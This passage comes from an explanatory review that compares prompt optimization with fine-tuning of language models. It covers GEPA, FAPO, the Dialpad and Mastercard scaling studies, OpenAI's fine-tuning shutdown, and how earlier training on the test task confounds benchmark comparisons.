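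A more serious worry is that the GRPO runs were too weak. On HotpotQA, 24,000 attempts gained one point, although the same weights scored 20 points higher with a better prompt. The researchers ran GRPO for 500 steps and accumulated results over 20 steps before each change to the weights. If both figures count the same kind of step, the weights changed only 25 times. The researchers tuned the learning rate and other settings by hand, but note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. The training set of 150 examples was also small. GPT-3's biggest jump on MNLI came between 100 and 1,000 examples.

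Agrawal and colleagues trained with LoRA, so they checked whether full fine-tuning would do better. On a simpler version of HoVer with two rounds of searching, GEPA's lead over full fine-tuning was about as large as its lead over LoRA had been. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the weak result on HoVer, but the check covered only one task and didn't test a longer run or more examples.

The other limitation is that only Qwen3 8B was both prompted and trained. GEPA raised the average of GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger commercial model, from 53.0 to 65.2, but there was no trained version for comparison. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by nine points. This suggests that much of what the search found was information about the tasks that another model could also use.

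### Later tests of prompt optimizers

In *FAPO*, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026) reran GEPA on the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and two other models, three times each. GEPA raised the average score in all 18 combinations of model and task. The gains ranged from under a point to 30 points, with a mean of 14. They used a stronger model to rewrite the prompts than the original study did. They did not fine-tune any models, so their results confirm GEPA's gains from prompting but not its lead over GRPO.

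The FAPO paper was written mainly to promote its own tool, in which the coding agent Claude Code reads through the failures and edits the system. FAPO could also change the system's steps, which goes beyond prompting. It beat GEPA in nine of the 12 combinations where it changed only prompts. On HotpotQA with GPT-5.4-mini, GEPA gained less than a point over the starting prompt and FAPO gained 14. So on at least some tasks, a prompt can score higher than the one GEPA finds.

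FAPO's record of its edits also shows that its gains on HotpotQA came from two rules about how to answer. The test counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so a full sentence containing the right name scores zero. With GPT-4.1-mini, telling the model to answer briefly raised the validation score from 39% to 66%, and telling it always to give an answer raised it to 70%. Fine-tuning can also teach an answer format, but here the prompt was enough. If Qwen3 8B also tended to answer at length, GRPO's reward should have trained that out, so the one-point gain from GRPO is another sign that the training was too weak.

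Sadjoli and colleagues found format problems as well. Their scoring program for GSM8K took the last number in a response as the answer, so when one model correctly concluded that Tom had 91 trees left after 10 years, the program read the answer as 10. With the optimized prompt, which asked for the final answer at the end, that model's score rose from 81% to 93%. This moved it from a tie for third among the five models to first, while the second-place model fell to last. Another model's score on extracting data from delivery notes rose from 25% to 73%, partly because it had been returning empty fields.

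Changes this large can decide a comparison between models. A small fine-tuned model may beat a large model that uses the standard prompt, then lose to it after a prompt search. The rankings come from single optimization runs, often on a few hundred test questions or fewer, so some of the smaller changes in rank are probably noise. The large changes show that an unoptimized prompt can substantially understate what a model can do.

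A prompt optimizer can also run out of budget before it tries a new prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, gave GEPA 250 calls to the task model in each of 105 runs across five models and seven benchmarks. In 86% of the runs, GEPA returned its starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." GEPA first scores the starting prompt on the whole validation set, which had 300 examples on five of the seven benchmarks, so on those five this step used up the budget.

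GEPA returns the starting prompt unchanged much less often when it has more calls. On Gemma-4-31B, the model that Liu and colleagues studied most closely, it did so in 71% of runs at 250 calls and 5% at 1,000, and its average score rose by almost five points. Liu and colleagues were introducing a competing optimizer for small budgets, so they had a reason to test GEPA where it does badly, and Agrawal and colleagues had used at least 1,800 attempts per task. Still, a study that reports a fine-tuning gap over "GEPA-optimized" prompts could be comparing fine-tuning with the starting prompt, so the number of calls and the text of the final prompt are both worth checking.

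### Optimizing the prompt and the weights together

Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* reports a test of fine-tuning and prompt optimization, both separately and together. GPT-4.1 had to extract structured records from business documents, some over 100 pages long. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 1.9 points, optimizing the prompt with GEPA raised it by 2.1, and fine-tuning followed by GEPA raised it by 4.8.

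Databricks concludes that prompt optimization can match or surpass fine-tuning. A difference of 0.2 points on part of a benchmark is effectively a tie, though a tie would still support the case for prompting. But when the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was also given an optimized prompt, it scored 2.7 points higher than the best-prompted version without fine-tuning. By that measure there is a fine-tuning gap, and the tie appeared only because the fine-tuned model was tested with the original prompt.

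The company has an interest in the result, since it sells a product that includes the optimizer and some of its researchers co-wrote the GEPA paper. It doesn't state how many labelled documents each method had, or how well it tuned the training run. It also says the GEPA version costs about 20% less to run than the fine-tuned one, which reflects OpenAI's higher prices for fine-tuned models, so a customer might choose the prompt even if training scored slightly higher.

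The combination came from BetterTogether, an earlier method described in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024). It searches for a good prompt, trains the model on its own successful answers, and can then search again for a prompt that suits the new weights. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA, GSM8K and a small flower-classification task, with three runs for each result. Prompt search was essential on every task, but in seven of nine pairings of model and dataset, the best score came from optimizing both the prompt and the weights.

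The Verilog study by Collini and colleagues reports enough detail to repeat this check on other models. They tested fine-tuned models on the benchmark's plain prompt and compared them with models without that fine-tuning, which used the best of their ten prompt set-ups. VeriReason's developers made its two models from Qwen2.5-Coder by supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The table shows the share of problems solved within ten attempts (pass@10) on two benchmarks, VeriThoughts and VerilogEval. It also includes the fine-tuned models' scores on their own best prompts.

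| Size | Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder, best prompt | VeriReason, plain prompt | VeriReason, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | VeriThoughts | 79.9% | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| 3B | VerilogEval | 41.8% | 48.0% | 56.7% |
| 7B | VeriThoughts | 89.6% | 86.7% | 92.9% |
| 7B | VerilogEval | 58.5% | 57.8% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuned models score higher in all four rows, by 2 to 15 points, when both sides use their best prompt, although they score lower in three of the four with the plain prompt. The prompts contained at most three worked examples, while the fine-tuned models had learned from a full training set. Scores in both "best prompt" columns are also slightly inflated, because each is the highest of ten scores on the test itself.

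The VeriThoughts models, which share a name with one of the benchmarks, do best with the plain prompt instead. With that prompt, the 7B version beat the best-prompted general and coding Qwen models of its size by at least six points on both benchmarks. The 14B version fell short on VerilogEval, where it solved 60.0% of problems within ten attempts, against 68.6% for the general Qwen2.5-14B with its best prompt. Evidently, a model fine-tuned on a limited dataset can score lower than a well-prompted model without that fine-tuning, especially on a benchmark other than the one it was trained for.

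Collini and colleagues also ran GEPA on Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4.1 nano, and it did no better than a structured prompt that asked for reasoning. When they gave it more examples and more rounds, the prompts became more detailed but the scores didn't improve. They think prompting couldn't improve these models further, because a prompt can't supply an understanding of hardware design that the model lacks. But GEPA's prompts were optimized on problems from a third benchmark, so they may have included rules that didn't suit the two tests. Prompt optimizers also failed on tasks at the investment firm Bridgewater, which were difficult because their rules were hard to write down.

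## The case that the gap shrinks as models grow

Some developers think fine-tuning added a lot to older models but has little to add to new ones. In their view, it mostly taught models to follow instructions and keep to a format, which the latest models do without it. Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* lists output formatting, tone and style as uses of fine-tuning that have largely disappeared for this reason. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) describes a broader version of the argument, in which the largest models keep getting better at more things and so need less adjustment. It also raises the objection that AI companies train their models heavily for a few uses, which may make the models less adaptable to others.

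The argument combines the claim that the gap is smaller for larger models within a family with the claim that it is smaller for a new generation of models than for the one before. Either claim could be true without the other, because a new generation usually brings new training data and methods as well as changes in size.

### OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning platform

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would close its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access that day, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs from the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. That may be soon, since Digital Matters'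 *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will go offline for developers eight days after new training jobs end.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explains the shutdown. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". It added that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

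This is a company's judgement about its own product, and the email as quoted includes no scores to support it. OpenAI knows how many of its customers fine-tune, but demand could have fallen without any change in the gap, because customers could mostly fine-tune only older models. OpenAI's *model optimization* guide lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for fine-tuning, and a developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, complained that o4-mini was the only option for reinforcement fine-tuning. Customers therefore had to choose between a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and a prompted GPT-5.5. The prompted GPT-5.5 could win even if fine-tuning it would have added as much as fine-tuning added to older models.

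OpenAI also had commercial reasons to close the platform, since running thousands of customers' separate models takes staff and computing power that it could use elsewhere. One developer in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI was short of chips, and another, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that it wanted to save money. The company's plans had certainly changed since 2024, when it promised in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* to keep investing in ways to customize its models.

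Cost may matter more than scores to customers, too. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, says that fine-tuning does work but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. According to Laurie Voss of Arize, a small number of companies with their own machine-learning teams now train models more than ever. Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude. (Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, and Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what goes into the prompt, so both companies benefit if developers give up fine-tuning.)

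### Prompting and fine-tuning several sizes of one model

The most direct way to test whether the gap shrinks as models grow is to prompt and fine-tune several models from one family on the same tasks. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, did this at Dialpad, which makes software for business calls. Their study includes six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, all already trained to follow instructions. Four of the eight tasks use public datasets, and the other four use transcripts of real calls handled with Dialpad's software.

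The prompted models received one plain instruction per task, with no examples and no search for better wording. For the fine-tuned scores, the researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each task, with between 200 and about 27,000 examples. The averages below combine accuracy on classification tasks with ROUGE-1 scores on writing tasks. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference answer.

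| Qwen3 size | Public tasks, prompted | Public tasks, fine-tuned | Gap | Dialpad tasks, prompted | Dialpad tasks, fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 31.7 | 54.2 | 22.5 | 19.6 | 59.3 | 39.7 |
| 1.7B | 43.6 | 56.7 | 13.1 | 31.8 | 64.5 | 32.7 |
| 4B | 48.7 | 58.0 | 9.3 | 41.8 | 68.7 | 26.9 |
| 8B | 51.6 | 58.6 | 7.0 | 44.7 | 69.1 | 24.4 |
| 14B | 52.1 | 58.8 | 6.7 | 51.2 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
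| 32B | 52.8 | 59.3 | 6.5 | 53.1 | 70.4 | 17.3 |

The gap narrows with each increase in model size because prompted scores rise more than fine-tuned scores. On Dialpad's tasks, the prompted score rises by 33.5 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the fine-tuned score by 11.1. But the gap hardly changes between 14 and 32 billion weights, so these results give little reason to expect it to reach zero in somewhat larger models.

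A better prompt would reduce these gaps, probably by more for the small models. On a Dialpad task that involves choosing a call's outcome from 30 categories, the smallest model was right 2.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The scoring required an exact match, as on HotpotQA, so a few examples in the prompt might have fixed some of these answers. Part of the narrowing may therefore occur because larger models perform better with a bare instruction, and the trend might be weaker if fine-tuning were compared with best-effort prompting.

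The trend also differs from task to task. For summarizing chat conversations, the gap was 11.6 points for the 0.6B model and 14.8 for the 8B model. For answering questions from help articles, fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score by 8.4 points but lowered the 8B model's by 9.4. That task had only 200 training examples, all simulated, while experts wrote the test answers. The larger model may have lost more by copying the simulated style than it gained from the training.

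Word-overlap scores can exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning, since a model can raise them just by learning the reference writer's habits. To check for this on the writing tasks, Laskar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rate the 8B model's answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the average rating from 3.92 to 4.11 on the public tasks and from 3.51 to 4.38 on Dialpad's own, so the improvement on Dialpad's tasks did not come only from matching words.

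Some studies find larger gains in larger models. *S0 Tuning* (2026) tested a light training method on four Qwen3.5 models, and the gain grew from 2.6 points at 0.8 billion weights to 23.6 at 4 billion and 44.0 at 9 billion. However, 16.7 of the 20.4 points of growth between the last two sizes come from the 9B model's lower starting score. The set-up prevented the models from reasoning in writing, which hurt the 9B model more, so it started at 32.1% while the 4B model started at 48.8%. After training, the 9B and 4B models scored 76.1% and 72.4% respectively.

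*LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) compares two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, that received the same training on questions from an engineering course. The larger model gained more on two measures of overlap with the reference answers, and the smaller one gained more on a third. The differences were small, so this is weak evidence for or against the gap shrinking as models grow.

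### The ceiling effect

A gap in points can also shrink because the prompted score is close to the maximum. If a model already answers 95% of questions correctly with prompting, fine-tuning can add at most 5 points. Suppose fine-tuning raises a small model's score from 50% to 90% and a large model's from 95% to 99%. The gap falls from 40 points to 4, but fine-tuning removes 80% of the errors in both cases.

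Something similar happened on one of Laskar and colleagues' public tasks, sorting customers' messages into 27 intents, such as cancelling an order. The table gives the gap both ways for that task and for the two classification tasks from Dialpad's calls.

| Task | Measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's intent | Gap in points | 52.8 | 31.9 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| | Errors removed | 86% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
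| Outcome of a call | Gap in points | 70.4 | 61.6 | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| | Errors removed | 73% | 72% | 76% | 75% |
| Purpose of a call | Gap in points | 36.0 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| | Errors removed | 40% | 41% | 29% | 32% |

On customers' intents, the gap in points is four-fifths smaller for the 8B model than for the smallest model, but fine-tuning removes a larger share of the 8B model's errors. The 8B model gets about one message in ten wrong when prompted and one in 200 when fine-tuned. On call outcomes, the gap falls by a third, while the share of errors removed stays about the same. Both measures fall only on the purpose of a call, and that test has 200 calls, so the drop from 40% to 32% could partly be chance.

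Both measures shrink as models grow when averaged over all the tasks. On Dialpad's tasks, fine-tuning closes 49% of the distance between the prompted average and 100 for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. On the public tasks, the figures are 33% and 14%. These shares are harder to interpret because a model could score 100 on word overlap only by reproducing the reference answers.

*How Small Can You Go?* (Huang, Drietomský and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mastercard, gives a cleaner example. Models had to turn the cramped text of a card transaction into ten fields, such as the merchant's name, city and phone number. The researchers wrote two prompts, each with detailed rules but no worked examples, and trained LoRA versions of the models on 6,125 transactions labelled by experts. The table shows each model's F1 score before and after training, using the better prompt for each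 separately. The last column shows how much of the shortfall from a perfect score was removed by training.

| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gap in points | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.51 | 87.35 | 86.84 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.65 | 93.93 | 68.28 | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.12 | 96.24 | 34.12 | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 27.06 | 94.61 | 67.55 | 93% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 55.05 | 95.10 | 40.05 | 89% |
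| Qwen 3.5 4B | 75.83 | 96.60 | 20.77 | 86% |

In both families, the gap in points falls by more than half as the models grow, but fine-tuning still removes around nine-tenths of the shortfall, though this share declines a little in the Qwen models. The fine-tuned scores are slightly too high, because Huang and colleagues saved 12 versions during most training runs and reported the one that scored highest on the test itself.

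The size of the gap also depends on the metric. F1 gives credit for each correct field, but if a system needs the whole record, how often all ten fields are right may matter. With its better prompt, the 4B Qwen model got every field right in 47% of transactions before fine-tuning and 92% after, a gap of 44 points, which is about twice the gap in F1.

The ceiling effect can't explain every case in which the gap shrinks. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) tested two Qwen models on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 possible intents. With a plain prompt listing all the options, the 0.6B model scored 22.2% and the 4B model 69.0%. Training on a mixture of intent-classification data raised these scores to 64.0% and 76.7%. The gap was therefore 41.8 points for the small model and 7.7 for the larger one, and the share of errors that training removed fell from 54% to 25%. But the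 small model is from the Qwen3 generation and the larger from Qwen3.5, so size may not be the only cause.

A prompted GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable commercial model, scored 86.0% on Banking77, well above both fine-tuned models. A result like this could lead a developer to give up fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would improve GPT-5.6 Sol. In Laskar and colleagues' study, by contrast, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights, fine-tuned on all the tasks together, beat every closed commercial model they prompted. Neither study ran a prompt search for its commercial models.

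### Abilities that appear first in fine-tuned models

A gap can also be small because a model is too weak for either method to work. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance with a few-shot prompt, and scores start to rise only when models pass a certain level of ability, a pattern researchers call emergence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that scores start to rise at a lower level of ability when models are fine-tuned on the task.

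They used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, including copies saved partway through pretraining. This gave them many models of different ability, which they measured by pretraining loss, $L$. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. They then prompted and fine-tuned the models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With either method, they could describe the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

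$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B.$$

Here $B$ is the score from guessing, $E$ is the loss at which the score begins to improve, and $A$ is how fast it improves after that. Fine-tuning increases $E$, which means that a model with a higher loss, and so a weaker one, can start to do the task. More training examples increase it further. Snell and colleagues modelled this effect as

$$E(D) = k \cdot (\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

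where $D$ is the number of training examples and the other letters are constants to fit.

The formula lets them predict when prompting will start to work. They fitted it to the 3B models, which all still scored close to chance when prompted, and then set $D$ to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. In effect, they treated few-shot prompting as fine-tuning on very little data. They then tested the prediction on larger models.

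On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. For MMLU and GSM8K, the prediction worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computation of the first model to succeed with a prompt. For the other two benchmarks, it needed models trained with about half. The researchers also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Even the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of these with a prompt. The researchers predicted that a prompted Llama 2 would start to make progress at about 325 billion weights, but they had no model of that size to test.

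These results support the claim that an ability may need fine-tuning in one model but only a prompt in a stronger one, which is one part of the case for a shrinking gap. Yet Snell and colleagues' formula does not imply that the gap shrinks. Suppose the score from guessing is zero, and scores rise by 10 points for each 0.1 fall in loss, starting at a loss of 2.1 with fine-tuning and 1.9 with prompting. With these invented values, the formula gives the numbers below.

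| Pretraining loss | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.8 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 1.6 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

In Snell and colleagues' formula, the gap grows as models improve and then stays constant. It would shrink only if the fine-tuned scores leveled off, for example near a ceiling. The constant gap is a product of their simplification, because they chose the formula to locate the point where scores begin to rise, not to describe scores well beyond it. The early growth, however, follows directly from what they observed. A study could therefore find a growing gap if it starts with very small models, or a shrinking gap on the same task if it starts with larger ones.

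Their prompts were ordinary few-shot prompts. On MMLU, going from no examples to five did not meaningfully change the point where scores began to rise. A form of prompt tuning had almost no effect either, while even the smallest possible LoRA moved the point about as far as full fine-tuning. This suggests that the weights have to change, but the researchers did not try a prompt optimizer or hundreds of examples in the prompt. They also leave open whether fine-tuning helps the model learn an ability faster or brings out one it already has.

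### From one generation to the next

A well-known result from OpenAI seems to show that a new general model made special training unnecessary. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's models on programming contests. o1 is a general model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1-ioi is o1 with further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, to prepare it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). o3 is o1's successor as a general model.

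OpenAI also built a system to choose which of o1-ioi's programs to submit. At the olympiad, the model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and the system grouped those that behaved alike, scored the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The ratings below are from simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming competition site.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
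| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full selection system | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 used only the original problem statements and a much simpler rule for choosing which programs to submit.

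Only the step from o1 to o1-ioi compares versions of the same model. The extra training raised the rating by 134 points, and the selection system added another 407. OpenAI's o3 is a different model that had much more reinforcement learning than either, and OpenAI credits its scores to that additional training. Its lead over o1-ioi therefore shows that a new generation can gain more than special training added to the old one, not that prompting works better than training. The study also doesn't show whether the gap shrank, because OpenAI didn't give o3 the same extra programming training and measure the gain.

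Even if the gap within each model stays the same, a developer may have reason to hesitate before paying for fine-tuning. If a new model will soon outperform a fine-tuned version of the old one, the fine-tuned version will be useful only briefly.

Newer models may also be easier to prompt. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) compares older and newer models from three companies on 218 Python programming tasks. Elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes lowered GPT-4o's score. But worked examples still helped Qwen2.5 substantially, as they had helped Qwen2. If plain prompts bring newer models closer to their best prompted scores, the gap measured with plain prompts alone will shrink, even if the gap over best-effort prompting stays the same. Newer models may have seen more of a benchmark's problems before the test, which can also raise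 their prompted scores.

Laskar and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison across generations because they cover Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion weights each, using the same prompts and training examples. The gap was 9.3 points for Qwen3 and 9.6 for Qwen3.5 on the public tasks, and 26.9 and 26.7 on Dialpad's tasks. It barely changed because the newer model was slightly better both before and after fine-tuning. This is only one pair of small models, and frontier models may have changed more between generations. But on the investment tasks at Bridgewater, the scores of successive frontier models have been roughly flat.

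## How earlier training on the test task changes the gap

A new model may gain little from task fine-tuning because it is more capable than older models, or because its developer has already trained it on similar tasks. In the second case, the prompted score includes part of the benefit of fine-tuning, so the gap between the prompted and fine-tuned scores is small even if the model is no more capable than older ones.

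Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish "training on the test task" from training on the test questions, which lets a model memorise the answers and makes its score misleading. Training a model on thousands of old multiple-choice questions, for example, is training on the test task. It will probably raise the model's score on a new multiple-choice exam, and it breaks no rule. Several developers described doing this kind of training from late 2023 on. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7, among others, put instruction data into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering, and the teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

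Developers can check for leaked questions and still train on the task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items to look for copies and close paraphrases. This kind of check guards against memorised answers, but it isn't meant to remove the benefit of training on the task.

Even a few examples of the test task in a model's training data may raise its score. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched for examples of RTE, the inference task, in the data used to turn LLaMA into two chat models, Vicuna and Alpaca. It found 33 in Vicuna's data and none in Alpaca's. Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on RTE and Alpaca 3.1% higher, though the two chat models differ in other ways too.

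Public rankings also give developers a reason to train models on the test task. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model this competition for rank mathematically and note that it is nicknamed "benchmaxxing".

### Two models with the same fine-tuned score

Suppose the software company tries three models on its support tickets. The second model's developer has already trained it on tickets from other companies, and the third is simply more capable. The numbers in this example are invented.

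| Model | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 55% | 85% | 30 |
| Newer model with practice | 78% | 85% | 7 |
| Newer, more capable model | 85% | 92% | 7 |

After fine-tuning, the older model and the newer model with earlier training on the task score the same. The 23-point difference between their prompted scores came from that earlier training, and fine-tuning on the company's own tickets removed it. The gap is 7 points for both newer models, so the company can't tell from the gap alone which kind of model it has. It can tell from the fine-tuned scores, because only the more capable model scores above 85%.

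### Giving 56 models the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this test to 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, and tested them all on MMLU and GSM8K with five examples in the prompt. This was the standard set-up of a public leaderboard, and they did not search for a better prompt.

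They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections for GSM8K.

Some newer models also had more computation in pretraining, which would raise their scores in any case. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted

$$A = \alpha \cdot \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

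Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the computation used in pretraining, $r$ the score from guessing and $\varepsilon$ random noise. Like the formula from Snell and colleagues, this one is flat until $\log C$ passes $c_e$, then rises at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older models with the same pretraining computation.

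Before the extra training, $\theta$ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Afterwards it was −0.5 on MMLU and close to zero on GSM8K, and neither was statistically significant. The older models caught up, often from scores no better than guessing, while most newer models gained comparatively little.

An appendix repeats the analysis on the change in each model's score after fine-tuning, which is the fine-tuning gap. At equal computation, the gap was smaller for newer models, by 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K. These gaps are measured against an ordinary five-shot prompt rather than best-effort prompting, so part of the difference may come from newer models being easier to prompt.

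The learning rates could have favoured the older models, so the researchers also searched for the best rate for each newer model while keeping the older models' rates unchanged. The newer models' lead on MMLU rose only to 0.5 points. The researchers found the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, although the newer ones started with a smaller lead.

### Practice or leaked questions

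The newer models' lead could also have come from leaked test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by changing the format of two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Questions in both have four possible answers. The standard format, called a cloze test, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing the model a list of options.

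With cloze tests, newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. A cloze version of MMLU removed their lead there. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice questions.

Other evidence suggests that knowing a fact and being able to pick it from a list are separate skills. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model could complete sentences with facts after 70,000 training steps but needed 99,000 to answer multiple-choice questions about them.

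The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead by fine-tuning copies of older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. Training both the copies and the originals further on the same data removed this lead too.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

On MMLU, the older models scored close to chance until pretraining reached about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly the amount used to train Pythia 6.9B, and then improved quickly. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a seventeenth as much. Accuracy also became much easier to predict, as a straight line relating it to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after. GSM8K showed a similar pattern, in line with what Snell and colleagues found.

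The sudden jump in MMLU scores seems to have come mostly from the multiple-choice format, which larger models or models with practice could handle. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found the jump when they used the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to the answers.

Practice can't explain every sudden ability, however. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies small Pythia models, with ten training runs at each size that start from different random weights. It builds on earlier work where models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the random start. In the Pythia models, abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned certain patterns for passing information between words. When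 runs differ mainly by chance, differences in the amount of task data are unlikely to explain these abilities.

### Rankings before and after training

If prompted scores partly reflect earlier training on the task, a model could rank high on one benchmark and low on another just because its developer prepared it for the first. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks. They scored each model on each benchmark twice, once with a plain prompt and no examples, and once after LoRA fine-tuning on that benchmark's training set of 1,000 to 50,000 examples. They tried three learning rates for each of the 1,464 pairs of model and benchmark and chose among them using separate validation data.

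Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings. It is 1 if two benchmarks put all the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average tau rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after, which means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Some of the prompted rankings clearly did not reflect the models' ability. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th, one place behind a GPT-2 model with 335 million weights, but it ranked 14th after training. A few examples in the prompt might have fixed much of this, as prompt optimization did for some models in Sadjoli and colleagues' rankings. The rise in agreement therefore shows that preparation matters, but not that it has to involve training.

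Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing trained scores when choosing a model to fine-tune, and prompted scores when choosing one to use as is. Trained scores can be hard to get, because many recent benchmarks come without training data and some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

### Training on the test questions without their answers

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replace the training set with reinforcement fine-tuning on the test questions. The method needs almost no labelled data and has two stages:

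1. The model practises on a single labelled example, with a reward for correct answers, until it has learned the format.
2. It then answers each test question 32 times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. The real answers play no part in this stage.

Suppose 14 of a model's 32 attempts at a maths problem give 16, ten give 8 and the rest are scattered. Training makes 16, the most common answer, more likely. The model's accuracy can then rise from 44% towards 100% if 16 is right, or fall from 31% towards zero if the right answer is 8. The method therefore works only if a model's most common answers are usually right.

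The labelled example matters most on unfamiliar tasks. On a clinical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, Wang and Heckel tried skipping the first stage with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, since attempts that all agree earn the full reward whether or not they are right. Its accuracy was 25%. (For the full method on this benchmark, they used four labelled cases, one for each diagnosis.)

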